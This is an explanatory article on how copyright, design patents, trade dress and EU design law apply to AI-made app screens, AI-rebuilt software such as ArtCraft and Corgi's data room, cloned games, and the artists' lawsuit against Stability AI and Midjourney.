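In 2024, Figma could say that it had done no AI training. It now has an in-house model, whose share of the work has doubled, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). For at least part of its service, Figma can therefore no longer refer questions about training to OpenAI or Amazon.

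Most of what people make with these tools never reaches the public. Figma's design chief, Loredana Crisan, said that people now create 17 times as many lines of code as before but release only 1.3 times as much, because they use much of the code to work out what the product should be. A copyright owner is unlikely to see an abandoned prototype, so the time to compare a screen with its competitors is before release.

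### Why Apple lost to Microsoft

In 1988, Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard, claiming that Windows and Hewlett-Packard's NewWave program copied the display of its Lisa and Macintosh computers, including their overlapping windows, pull-down menus, and folder and document icons. Apple wanted the court to compare the overall look of the products, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994). That ruling still governs interface cases in California.

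A 1985 licence weakened Apple's copyright case against Microsoft. It let Microsoft use some of Apple's visual displays, and the trial judge found that it covered all but ten of the 189 similarities Apple listed between its displays and later versions of Windows. The court then excluded the remaining elements that copyright does not protect. Using windows, icons and menus to run a computer is an idea, so Apple could not get what the court called "patent-like protection for the idea of a graphical user interface". Some other features had too few alternatives to count as anyone's expression. For example, a programmer who wants to show several windows at once can tile or overlap them, but has few other options.

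Apple still had some protection for how it had chosen and arranged the parts, but it was thin. The court held that Apple could win on its display as a whole only if the other product was virtually identical. Apple had not tried to meet that standard in the trial court, so it lost.

The Ninth Circuit explained when each standard applies in a 2010 dispute over Bratz dolls. If there are many ways to express an idea, protection is broad and a substantially similar work infringes. If there are only a few, protection is thin and only a virtually identical work infringes. Most interfaces get thin protection. People expect a close button in a corner and a list that scrolls, and a designer who departs from these conventions to avoid a lawsuit will produce a worse app.

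### Lotus v. Borland and the menu

Some parts of an interface may get no copyright protection, however original they are. Lotus sold the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, Lotus 1-2-3. Users chose from 469 commands, such as Copy, Print and Quit, arranged in more than 50 menus and submenus. They could also store a sequence of commands as a macro, a short program that repeats a task. Borland wrote its own code for a rival spreadsheet, Quattro, but included an option that reproduced the Lotus menus so that customers could switch without relearning the commands or rewriting their macros. Lotus sued over the words and structure of the menus.

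The trial court found infringement, but the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, reversed that ruling in 1995. American copyright law excludes any "method of operation", and the judges held that the menus were one because users worked the program through them. They compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder, which are still how people operate the machine even though someone may have made creative choices in labelling and arranging them. The Supreme Court split four to four the next year, which left the decision standing without making it binding elsewhere. Other appeal courts have read the exclusion more narrowly, so a company that copies a long and unusual set of menus takes more of a risk outside the First Circuit.

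The judges in *Lotus* also said that the look of the program's screens was not part of its method of operation, because it had little to do with how people controlled the program. They did not decide whether the look was protected. A weather app has few controls, so *Lotus* would exclude only the scrolling and tapping from protection, and a court would apply the kind of filtering used in *Apple v. Microsoft* to nearly everything else.

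### The weather app under the test

Suppose a startup releases a weather app built from a Make Designs draft, and Apple sues for copyright infringement in California. Apple would have to identify what it claims to own, and the judge would probably sort the parts of Apple's screen roughly like this.

| Part of the screen | What survives filtration |
|---|---|
| City name at the top | Nothing. It is a fact, and the user needs to know which city the forecast is for. |
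| Large temperature | Nothing. The number is a fact, and printing the main fact largest is common practice. US copyright does not cover the typeface design. |
| Hourly strip | Nothing by itself. Hours run in order, and many weather apps show them in a row. |
| Ten-day bars | Very little. A bar that shows a range is a way of presenting data. The exact shading might count towards the arrangement. |
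| Sun, cloud and moon icons | The particular drawing, if it has any flourish. The idea of a cloud for cloudy weather is free. |
| Background art | A good deal. A sky can look a thousand ways, and Apple's artists chose one. |
| Exact arrangement | The combination of order, sizes, spacing, card shapes and colours, with thin protection. |

The temperature bars Gruber pointed to are the best evidence of copying in fact, because a designer who had never seen Apple's app would probably not come up with them. They do much less to prove that anyone took protected expression, so they are among the weakest elements for Apple to claim. They may not even have been Apple's idea, since Dark Sky, an app Apple bought in 2020, had already shown daily ranges as bars.

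The icons could be a minor issue. Apple gives developers a large set of symbols, including weather symbols, and lets them use these in apps for Apple devices. If the startup's cloud icons came from that set and its app runs on an iPhone, the startup has permission to use them.

How closely the startup's screen must match Apple's to infringe depends on which part Apple relies on. If the screen has the same blocks in the same order, but with square cards, different spacing, its own icons and a plain blue background, Apple has no copyright case, because the remaining similarities are free for anyone to use. If the startup changed only the city and the numbers, and the card shapes, spacing, type sizes, shading and icons all match, the screen is virtually identical and Apple can sue over the arrangement even though every part is ordinary. If the startup moved everything around but kept Apple's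 picture of rain clouds, it could infringe by using the picture alone, under the usual test of substantial similarity, because a weather forecast doesn't require that particular picture.

Reporters described Allen's drafts as almost identical to Apple's app. That is close to the similarity Apple would need to show that the drafts infringe its arrangement, and a court would want to measure how closely they match. A jury might well sympathise with Apple, but the case would first have to pass the extrinsic test.

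### Design patents

Apple would probably not rely on copyright alone. A design patent protects how a product looks, including icons and layouts shown on a display, for 15 years from the day the US Patent and Trademark Office grants it. The owner must apply, generally within a year of showing the design to the public, and the design must be new, ornamental and not an obvious variation on earlier ones.

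A screen infringes a design patent if an ordinary observer, familiar with earlier designs and paying the attention that buyers usually pay, would be deceived into thinking it is the same as the patented design. The patent owner compares the startup's screen with the drawings in the patent and does not have to prove copying. Someone who drew the screen independently, without ever seeing the original, can still infringe. Arguments about an AI tool's training data, its access to the original or the source of a template therefore don't affect liability.

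Awards can also be very large, because a design patent's owner can claim the infringer's total profit on the article that carries the design. In 2012 a California jury found that Samsung phones infringed Apple design patents, one of which covered a grid of colourful icons on a black screen. In 2018, after years of appeals, another jury awarded Apple $539 million, nearly all of it for the design patents.

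A startup can search design patents before it releases an app, but it cannot easily do the same for copyright. Searching the patents is tedious because large technology companies hold many of them on parts of screens. The drawings often use broken lines for the parts that the owner does not claim, so a patent may cover only the arrangement of a few boxes. A patent with few solid lines can be easier to infringe than one on a whole screen.

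### Trade dress

Trade dress is the overall look of a product when customers recognise it as a sign of who made it. It is a kind of trademark, and an owner can sue without registering it. The owner must prove that the look is not functional, that the public connects it with one source, and that the later product is likely to confuse people about who made or approved it. Copying is not required here either, though proof of deliberate copying can help.

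Interface claims usually fail because the features at issue are functional, meaning they are essential to the product's use or affect its cost or quality. In the Samsung case, the 2012 jury also found that Samsung's phones diluted Apple's trade dress, which included rows of colourful icons with rounded corners. In 2015 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, overturned that finding because the features all made the phone more useful. Icons, for instance, help people find their apps.

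Apple could easily show that people recognise its Weather app, since millions see it daily. The rest of its claim would be harder to prove, partly because the large temperature, hourly strip and compact ten-day list are all useful. The claim would be stronger if the startup had also taken the app's name or icon, because a customer browsing an app store might then think Apple had made it.

### Interfaces in the European Union

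The *BSA* case, C-393/09, began when the Czech culture ministry refused to let a software association act as a collecting society for computer programs. In December 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held that a graphical interface is not protected as part of a computer program, because copying the interface does not reproduce the program. But the interface can be protected as a work in its own right, like a drawing, if it is its author's own intellectual creation. To decide this, national courts must look at how the author arranged the components and disregard any that differ only because of their technical function.

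The court explained how to judge copying in *Mio and konektra*, two furniture cases it decided together on 4 December 2025. One concerned a Swedish chain's dining table, and the other a German online shop that sold parts for the USM Haller shelving system. The court held that copying depends on whether creative elements of the protected work recognisably reappear in the later product. It does not matter whether the products make the same overall impression, or how far the earlier work's originality exceeds the minimum needed for protection. The court also held that everyday objects do not have to meet a higher standard of originality than other works. Their design still has to reflect the designer's personality through free choices, and choices dictated by technical needs do not count.

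A European judge would therefore ignore the weather apps' overall similarity and look for particular creative elements that had been copied. Apple's painted sky is the obvious one, and if it recognisably appeared in the startup's app, an otherwise different layout would not prevent infringement. The ruling leaves no obvious room for the American idea of thin protection, under which a less original work is infringed only by a closer copy. In practice, a plain screen may get about the same protection in Europe and the US, because it has so few creative elements that only a close copy would take any. British law is nearer the American view. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal found that charts in a share-options program were original enough for copyright, but said that only a close copy of something so simple would infringe.

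Unlike copyright, EU design law compares the overall impressions that designs make. To be protected, a design must be new and have individual character, meaning that it gives an informed user, someone who knows such products well, a different overall impression from earlier designs. A later design infringes if it does not give that user a different overall impression, and courts take into account how much freedom the designer had. Because convention settles so much of a weather screen's layout, small differences could be enough to avoid infringement. Since May 2025, the legislation has explicitly listed graphical user interfaces among the things a design can cover.

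In the EU, owners can register a design for up to 25 years, and independent creation is no defence to infringing a registered design, as with an American design patent. Unregistered designs are protected only against copying, for three years after the public in the EU first sees them. Apple introduced the current look of its Weather app in June 2021, so any unregistered right had expired a few weeks before Allen typed his prompt.

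### JoyIn's complaint about OpenAI's website

On 10 September 2026, JoyIn, a robotics startup in Suzhou, China, published an open letter accusing OpenAI of copying its ideas and website. The company had just announced Aether, a model that controls humanoid robots. According to *JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its ideas and website* (Constantin, 2026), JoyIn's chief executive, Guo Renjie, compared Aether's website with the page OpenAI had put up a week earlier for its GPT-6 Astra model and called the likeness "pixel-level" copying. In the letter, JoyIn identifies particle effects as the core idea of the design.

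According to JoyIn's letter, its Aether site went live at the end of July, more than two months before OpenAI's page, but OpenAI's page appeared on 3 September, only about five weeks later. That is long enough to copy a web page, though a page for a major launch may well have been in development for longer. OpenAI could also have chosen a dark background and drifting particles without seeing JoyIn's site.

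JoyIn compiled a comparison that lists more than ten similarities. Some are broad ideas, such as the idea that AI is a non-human mind which people grow more than they build, a theme of "An Alien Mind", an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published on 6 September. Copyright does not protect ideas like that in China or anywhere else. *一家中国初创企业三问OpenAI，官网、概念、理念怎么都撞了？* (2026), a report from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, describes Aether's website as dark and cosmic with flowing paths of energy, and OpenAI's as dark and abstract. It adds that JoyIn's statement spoke of high similarity and of who came first, which is milder than the letter's "pixel-level", and cautions against concluding too quickly that there was plagiarism.

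On that description, JoyIn has a weak copyright case. A dark screen with glowing particles is a common way to suggest space or intelligence, and anyone can use the technique. JoyIn would need to show the same particular shapes, movements and composition, or the same code. If "pixel-level" is literally true, playing two recordings side by side should show this. JoyIn might also use China's unfair competition law, which forbids a business from using another's web page in a way that misleads the public. That rule applies only if the page already had some reputation, and JoyIn's was five weeks old.

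In these reports, JoyIn has not accused OpenAI of using an AI tool to draw the page. But Guo's letter called the copying a "direct distillation", a term that normally means training one model on another's output, and Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, also reported an accusation of that kind. According to the letter, JoyIn's lawyers had started a lawsuit, but in CNBC's translation the company was beginning the process of filing one. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNBC. As of early December, there was no public sign of a filed complaint or of which country's court would hear it.

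## Apps and games rebuilt with AI coding tools

In 2026, programmers began using AI coding tools to rebuild whole products from what is visible on screen. The programmer describes the product or supplies screenshots, and the tool writes new code, runs it, compares the result with the original and keeps correcting the code. Copyright offers the original's owner limited protection because it does not cover what a product does. The owner has to identify copied code, words or pictures, and may argue that the model was trained on the original.

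### Papermark's words in Corgi's data room

A data room is a private website where a company shares confidential documents, typically with investors, and can see who opens them. Papermark makes data-room software and publishes its code. On 24 June, Corgi (2026), an insurance startup, announced Dataroom, which offers secure sharing, e-signatures and data rooms. Within days Papermark's co-founder, Marc Seitz, accused Corgi of infringing Papermark's copyright and breaking its licence, and called the product "fraud".

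Seitz posted screenshots in which the two products described the same features in the same words, according to Julie Bort's TechCrunch report, included in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI and Anthropic wrestle with White House review process*. Corgi told TechCrunch, "No code was used from Papermark." Its chief executive, Nico Laqua, posted evidence that the products ran on different code. According to Open Source For You, Laqua attributed the similarities to "vibe coding", in which people tell an AI tool what to build and barely read the code. He also said Corgi "should've leaned more into our own language and visual choices".

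Having different code is a good defense against a claim that code was copied, but Papermark's screenshots were about text. Copyright can cover the sentences on a screen whether someone copies them from the source files or from the screen itself. Matching sentences are also strong evidence that copying took place, since two teams might both write "Allow downloads" but would be unlikely to write the same explanations for a whole list of features.

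It is less clear that Corgi took protected expression. There are only a few ways to tell a user that a link will expire, and most of the labels are short phrases, so a judge would probably exclude each one from protection. Papermark would have a stronger argument based on its longer descriptions and its selection and order of the whole set.

Two such products can look alike without copying. Many startups build their screens from the same free kits of buttons, tables and dialog boxes, such as shadcn/ui, and AI coding tools often choose those kits unless the programmer asks for something else. Data rooms also have their own conventions. Papermark calls itself "the open-source DocSend alternative", referring to an older document-sharing service, so Corgi and Papermark may share some features because both resemble DocSend. Shared kits explain matching cards and switches well, but not matching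 sentences, because the kits don't supply the descriptions.

The accusation that Corgi broke Papermark's licence depends mostly on whether Corgi used Papermark's code. Papermark combines the GNU Affero General Public License with a commercial licence, according to Is It Really FOSS?'s *Papermark*, which adds that much of the open code seems to rely on the commercial part. If Corgi had built on the open code, the Affero licence would have required it to offer its modified source code to anyone using its version over the internet. Using the commercial code would have required a subscription. Rebuilding the features from scratch triggers neither requirement. No report of a lawsuit had appeared by early December 2026.

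### ArtCraft's versions of seven Adobe programs

In early October the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of free, open-source substitutes for Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. Thomas built them in the programming language Rust with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, partly out of annoyance at Adobe's cancellation fees, and predicted "100% parity within a month", according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. Thomas soon told the forum Hacker News that the project was nowhere near ready. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reported that the project's roadmap rated it less than half ready (45%) for real work, and estimated that AI agents would need another 2,300 to 4,100 hours to match Adobe's programs fully. By 13 October ArtCraft was expanding to programs similar to Microsoft Office, according to Harper's *AI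 Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (2026).

Ernie Smith tried the apps for Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026). They were fast and familiar, and took up tens of megabytes compared with hundreds for Adobe's, but their colour pickers and secondary menus were rough. PhotoCraft, the Photoshop substitute, let him enter a colour as a code, but DesignCraft, the InDesign substitute, did not. The apps' names and icons differ from Adobe's, and the resemblance is mainly in the layout and in what the tools do. Apple's loss to Microsoft suggests that Adobe would need to show a nearly identical screen to win a copyright claim over layout.

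Thomas describes the apps as clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and observation of how Adobe's software works, without its code or artwork. PhotoCraft, for instance, uses Adobe's published specification of the PSD file format. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, pointed out that outsiders do not know how much of the code Claude wrote, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim would stand up to scrutiny. Anthropic released the model on 22 September, so if Thomas did all the work with it, the first versions took about two weeks.

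### What anyone may copy from a program

The closest precedent concerns statistics software. SAS Institute sells a system in which customers write their analyses in the SAS language. World Programming, a British company, built a rival system that could run the same customers' programs. Its staff bought a learning edition of SAS's system, studied how it behaved and read the manuals, but had no access to SAS's source code.

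In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that someone with a licensed copy may observe and test the program to work out the ideas behind it, even if the licence forbids this. But an English judge found that World Programming's user manual had copied too much of the wording in SAS's manuals.

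World Programming fared worse in the United States, where a federal court in North Carolina found that it had broken the learning edition's licence and obtained the software by fraud, and ordered it to pay about $79 million. In a separate copyright case, the Federal Circuit ruled for World Programming in 2023 because SAS had not shown which parts of its input formats and output designs were protected. So someone who rebuilds Photoshop by studying a licensed copy could comply with copyright law and still owe Adobe damages for breach of contract, since commercial licences commonly forbid reverse engineering.

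*Google v. Oracle* (2021) went further, because Google had copied actual code. It copied about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code", which names each ready-made task and specifies how programmers call it, so that Java programmers could write Android apps using commands they already knew. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the copied lines and held by six votes to two that copying them was fair use. The majority gave weight to programmers' existing skills and to Google's use of the code on a new platform.

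A developer could make a similar case for keeping Photoshop's shortcuts and tool names, since designers have spent years learning them. The argument is weaker for ArtCraft than it was for Google, because PhotoCraft is for people who pay for Photoshop, while Android ran on smartphones, where Oracle had struggled to compete. But ArtCraft may not need fair use if it copied only names, functions and file formats, and the First Circuit's ruling on the Lotus menus would support that.

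Copyright can protect Adobe's code, icons, sample pictures and help pages, and a coding agent might add any of them to an app without the developer noticing. Adobe could also sue over patents. In 2002 a jury awarded it $2.8 million against Macromedia over a patent on tabbed palettes, the small panels that users can group together.

### How a clean room works

The clean-room method is a way of producing evidence that nobody copied code. It usually has three steps:

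1. One team studies the original, sometimes including its code, and writes a specification of what the new program must do.
2. A lawyer removes anything from the specification that could be the original author's expression.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes the program from the specification.

Phoenix Technologies used this clean-room method in 1984 to make its own version of the software that starts an IBM personal computer, which helped other companies sell compatible machines. The law does not require a clean room, but the method is useful because its records can show that a similarity came from the task itself. In 1989 a California judge relied on this reasoning in a dispute between NEC and Intel over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip. An engineer working in a clean room had produced code with many of the same features, which suggested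 that the hardware required them.

A coding model can replace the second team in a clean-room rewrite, but nobody can guarantee that its training data did not include the original. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, its reply included the caveat that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. That describes the problem fairly, although a model's account of itself is not evidence of what its training data contained.

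A developer can at least control what the model sees while it works. One AI agent can study the original and write a specification, and a second agent, started in a new session, can build the new version from that document alone. Logs of every file each agent opened are a more reliable record than an engineer's memory. However, if both agents run on the same model, they share whatever it learned in training.

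A program's existing test suite can sometimes serve as the specification for rebuilding it. A test suite is a collection of checks that run the program on many inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Simon Willison wrote in *tldraw issue* that a comprehensive test suite is now enough for AI to rebuild an open-source library from scratch, even in another programming language. The makers of tldraw, a drawing library, decided to move their tests to a private repository, apparently because Cloudflare had used AI to port the web framework Next.js in a week. Tests are nearly ideal for a clean room because they describe what the program should do without showing how the original does it.

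Some products sold as clean-room copies start from the original code. Malus.sh, a satirical site that takes real payments, uses AI to turn any software a customer supplies into a version free of the original licence, according to 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*. If the model sees the original source while writing the new version, the process is closer to translation, and an author's rights include translations and other adaptations. The developer would have to show that the new version kept only the original's functions and ideas. The headline's claim that the tool doesn't violate copyright is therefore too confident.

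After the source code of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, leaked, the company sent 8,100 takedown notices over direct copies, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. A "clean" version, rewritten from TypeScript into Python, appeared overnight. Changing the programming language does not by itself avoid infringement, any more than translating a novel into French would. Whether a rewrite infringes depends on whether the rewriter worked from the leaked files and how much of their expression survived.

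Clean-room claims are hard to check when the program is large. The developer of Paint.NET, an image editor, had Claude write what the developer calls a clean-room replacement for Direct2D, Microsoft's drawing software. The developer said it was impossible to review all 180,000 lines (quoted in Willison, 2026). Software can compare that much code with public repositories, but outsiders cannot compare it with Microsoft's secret source code.

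### Whether training counts as access

The owner of a public program can argue that training on it is the fullest form of access, because it helped set the weights that produced the new program. In a clean-room rewrite, a company would keep an engineer who had studied the original code off the team writing the new code, even if the engineer claimed to have forgotten it. Altai avoided liability for its rewrite by assigning it to programmers who had not worked on the copied version, but the user of a coding model cannot remove one program's influence from the weights.

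The defence can reasonably answer that a program may be one of many millions in the training data and leave no detectable trace. If being in the data always counted as access, every owner of public code could establish access against every user of the model, and the access requirement would stop separating likely copying from coincidence. The user may also never have heard of the original. Experienced programmers have read a lot of other people's code too, and that doesn't disqualify them from writing their own.

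The owner probably has the better argument on access, but under *Skidmore* proving access does not reduce the similarity the owner must show. Access matters most when the programs share something that a second programmer might or might not have thought of independently. A human clean room could have removed the suspicion of copying, but the suspicion remains when the model was trained on the original. No court is known to have decided this point for a program rebuilt with AI.

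The argument could work well for Papermark because its code is public, though the matching words on the screens probably make it unnecessary. Adobe's position is much weaker because Photoshop's current source code is secret, so a model is more likely to have learned about the program from manuals, tutorials and screenshots. The Computer History Museum published the source code of an early version in 2013, but it was mostly Pascal from 1990 and would be of little use to someone writing a modern editor in Rust.

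ArtCraft may face more risk from other people's code. GIMP and Krita are open-source image editors, and much of their code is under the GNU General Public License. If Claude reproduced a substantial passage from either, ArtCraft would have to comply with that program's licence, even though Thomas had never seen the code and had taken nothing from Adobe. Thomas can reduce this risk by checking ArtCraft's code against public repositories.

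### Games copied before they come out

AI training can hardly explain the copying of *Sloppy Forgeries*, an unreleased game in which players race to reproduce famous paintings with crude tools. Its designer, Jonah Warren, posted clips on Instagram that drew tens of thousands of views. In May a commenter joked about copying the game on Roblox, a platform where users, many of them children, make and play games. Klepek (2026) reported in *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries* that *Closest Painting Wins* appeared there on 25 June and that people had since played it more than 4.5 million times.

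The Roblox game's page lists *Sloppy Forgeries* as the inspiration, a credit that Warren suspects is there to attract Google searches. The creator did not answer Klepek's request for comment. The episode shows that someone can clone a game from clips before its release, but although Roblox encourages creators to use AI tools, nobody has established whether they helped to make this clone. Even so, fear of clones led Warren to release *Sloppy Forgeries* months early, and the developer of another game, *Revamp*, cancelled a public playtest in case people used AI to reverse-engineer the game and publish a clone first.

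The leading American ruling on cloned games is *Tetris Holding v. Xio Interactive* (2012), from a federal court in New Jersey. Xio had made an iPhone game called *Mino* and admitted that it had studied and copied Tetris. It argued that it had taken only the rules and functions. Judge Freda Wolfson agreed that the rules were free to copy, but found that Xio had also copied the way Tetris expressed them. She ruled against Xio without a trial. The two games looked so alike that a viewer would have to "squint to find distinctions".

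Applied to a close clone of *Sloppy Forgeries*, the ruling would work roughly like this.

| Element | In the Tetris ruling | In a painting game |
|---|---|---|
| The basic game | Free. Players turn falling pieces to complete lines, which vanish. | Free. Players copy a picture against the clock and the closest copy wins. *Clone-a-Lisa* and *Forgeous* used similar ideas in 2023. |
| The main artwork | Expression. The pieces had a particular colouring, shading and brick pattern. | Warren's simplified versions of the paintings are expression. The *Mona Lisa* is not Warren's, so a rival may simplify it differently. |
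| The designer's settings | The board, ten squares by twenty, counted in Tetris's favour. | The exact set of colours and brush sizes might count a little. Offering a few crude brushes is an idea. |
| Feedback to the player | The faint "ghost" of a landing piece and the display of the next piece counted too. | A score is free. A distinctive way of showing it on the screen is expression. |
| The end of the game | Squares filled the board automatically, which counted. | A copied closing animation would count, but announcing a winner would not. |

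Wolfson noted that the smaller elements, such as the size of the board, might not have been enough by themselves, but they counted because the games were overwhelmingly similar. Warren would therefore have a strong claim against a game that reproduced the simplified paintings, the palette and the scoring display together, and a very weak one against a game that borrowed the idea and drew everything afresh. Someone who told an AI tool to "make this game" and attached a few frames from a clip could easily get the first kind. The clip shows none of the code, but copyright in a game often protects the pictures.

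Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Tetris*, and a California judge would also consider the karate case, in which the shared features came from the sport. Painting against the clock determines less of what appears on the screen than karate does, which helps Warren. In Seattle in 2012, another federal judge let the makers of *Triple Town*, a matching game with bears, sue over a close imitation with yetis.

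A thorough change of theme can defeat such a claim. The makers of *Bang!*, a card game set in the Wild West, sued over *Legends of the Three Kingdoms*, which had very similar rules and character abilities but was set in ancient China. In 2016 a Texas court ruled against them because the rules and abilities were not protected expression. Redrawing a game in another setting used to take artists weeks or months, but an AI tool can now do much of it in an afternoon, so a cloner who knows about the *Tetris* ruling can avoid the same outcome with little work.

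Simon Carless, who runs a game research company, told Klepek that a Roblox copy does not necessarily reduce sales on Steam, the main shop for PC games, because the audiences are largely separate. But he thought such a copy was a sign that the developer should release the game as quickly as possible. The timing bothered Warren most, and Warren would have accepted copies that came out after *Sloppy Forgeries*.

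## The artists' lawsuit against Stability AI and the question of style

Illustrators complain that an image generator can draw any subject in a style people recognise as one artist's. In January 2023, three artists sued the companies behind some of the best-known generators. Nearly four years later, no court has decided whether those companies trained their models lawfully or whether any picture the models produced infringes copyright.

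### The 2023 complaint and the first dismissal

Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* on 13 January 2023 on behalf of themselves and other artists, according to Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024). They sued Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion the previous August, and Midjourney, which runs its own generator. They also sued DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, because it had added a generator called DreamUp that runs on Stable Diffusion.

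Stability trained Stable Diffusion with lists of captions and web addresses compiled by LAION, a German organisation. The lists contain no pictures, so anyone who trains on them has to download the pictures first. The artists' simplest claim is that this downloading copied their work without permission. They also claimed that the finished model contained compressed copies of the training pictures and that everything it produced was an unlawful adaptation of them, although they conceded that an output was unlikely to match any particular picture closely. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists their other claims, which included the removal of copyright information, misuse of the artists' names, unfair competition and, against DeviantArt, breach of contract.

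In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the artists' claims but let them amend their complaint. He kept only the claim that Stability had copied Andersen's pictures to train the model. Andersen could not know exactly which pictures Stability had used, and Orrick did not require that at this stage. She had searched for her name on haveibeentrained.com, a site that shows whether someone's work is in certain training datasets, and Orrick accepted the results as enough for the time being, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023).

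The artists had not explained their claim about compressed copies, so Orrick told them to say whether they meant that the model stored the pictures or held mathematical instructions from which someone could rebuild them. He also told them to give supporting facts.

### What survived in August 2024

The artists filed a new complaint that added seven plaintiffs, including the fantasy painters Grzegorz Rutkowski and Gerald Brom, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. They dropped the claim that every output was an adaptation of their work, according to Revision Legal's *Update on AI and Copyrights*. Orrick ruled on the new complaint on 12 August 2024 in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024).

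| Claim | Against | Orrick's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pictures to train a model | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Goes ahead. Stability and Runway did not ask him to dismiss it. |
| The trained model is itself a copy or adaptation of the pictures | All four | Goes ahead |
| Inducing users to infringe | Stability, Runway | Goes ahead |
| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Goes ahead |
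| Removing copyright information | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Out for good |
| Profiting unjustly from the artists' work | All four | Out, with one more chance to amend |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Out for good |

The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) called this "a very big win" for the artists, though at that early stage their claims only had to be plausible. Orrick repeatedly said he would test the evidence later, on summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute.

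To argue that the model is itself a copy, the artists relied heavily on a statement by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited researchers who had got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some training pictures, and showed pictures that the generators had made when the artists typed in their own names. Orrick reasoned that a work stored only as a mathematical representation can still be a copy, much as a film is the same film on videotape or disc. Another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, had rejected a similar claim about a text model trained on books, but Orrick thought the image models and the allegations about them were materially different.

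Mostaque's claim cannot be true of every picture. If the lists pointed to five billion pictures, as the artists say, a two-gigabyte file has less than half a byte for each, and a single letter of text takes a whole byte. The model can still hold some pictures closely enough to reproduce them. So even if the theory succeeds, an artist may have to show that the model holds that artist's own registered work. A search on haveibeentrained.com cannot show this.

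This argument matters most to DeviantArt, which never trained a model and only gave its members a way to use one. The copyright claim against it therefore depends on whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' work. DeviantArt objected that if it was liable, so were the millions of people who had downloaded the same software. Orrick found that the artists had alleged enough for the claim to proceed, though they had not shown any DreamUp picture that resembled their work.

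The companies made the same objection about outputs generally. Runway argued that the artists had to identify pictures substantially similar to their own. Midjourney argued that the examples might share only unprotected elements with the artists' works, or might derive from works the artists had never registered. Orrick replied that the artists had offered the examples to make their account of the models plausible, and that the examples did not have to establish infringement by themselves. He found the usual similarity cases unhelpful because the artists alleged that the models had both trained on their works and used them while running. He left open whether the artists would still have to show substantial similarity for some of their theories. The artists have reached this stage without showing that a particular output copies a particular picture, but they will probably have to show that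 to survive summary judgment on outputs.

The claim that Stability induced users to infringe also rested partly on Mostaque's interview remark, which Stability dismissed as an isolated choice of words. Orrick found it plausible that Stability had built the product to make infringement easy. After *Cox v. Sony*, the artists will probably need more evidence of intent than that remark.

Orrick dismissed the claim about removing copyright information because no output was identical to a plaintiff's work. Judge Tigar had applied the same rule to GitHub Copilot. The Ninth Circuit's different reasoning in the GitHub appeal would not have helped the artists either.

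### Midjourney's list of names

One part of the case comes close to claiming rights in a style. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of about 4,700 artists' names on the chat service Discord to show which styles the generator could produce. The list included Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Brom and Julia Kaye, who draws three-panel comics. They claim that the list misled people into thinking they had endorsed the product, and that the distinctive look of each artist's work is protected as trade dress.

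Their complaint described each of those looks in about a sentence. Rutkowski is known for lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, and Kaye for black-and-white comics inked loosely with a thin pen. The artists argued that Midjourney's software can produce such a look when prompted with the artist's name because it includes CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which steers the image towards the prompt. They called it a trade-dress database.

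Midjourney cited a leading trademark treatise, which says courts have almost uniformly refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. Orrick agreed that some of the descriptions were vague and that the artists had no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" in general. He let the claims proceed because of how the descriptions, the list and the software worked together. The endorsement claim looks much stronger than the other, since it concerns Midjourney's use of the artists' names in its publicity and would not stop anyone from painting like them.

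### The timetable

The case now consists of copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney over names and trade dress. On 28 September 2026 Orrick gave the artists more time, over Stability's opposition, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The parties' first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and their motions on 17 June 2027. On 29 September 2027 Orrick will hear argument on summary judgment and on class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a whole group of artists. There is no trial date. Orrick, who had already moved the hearing once in 2026, wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

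### Why nobody owns a style

Copyright protects particular works, not styles. Many works can share a style, so a copyright in the style would also cover works that nobody has made yet. In 1972 a federal judge in Illinois explained that Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women but could not stop another artist from painting three women in the Cubist style, unless that artist substantially copied Picasso's version.

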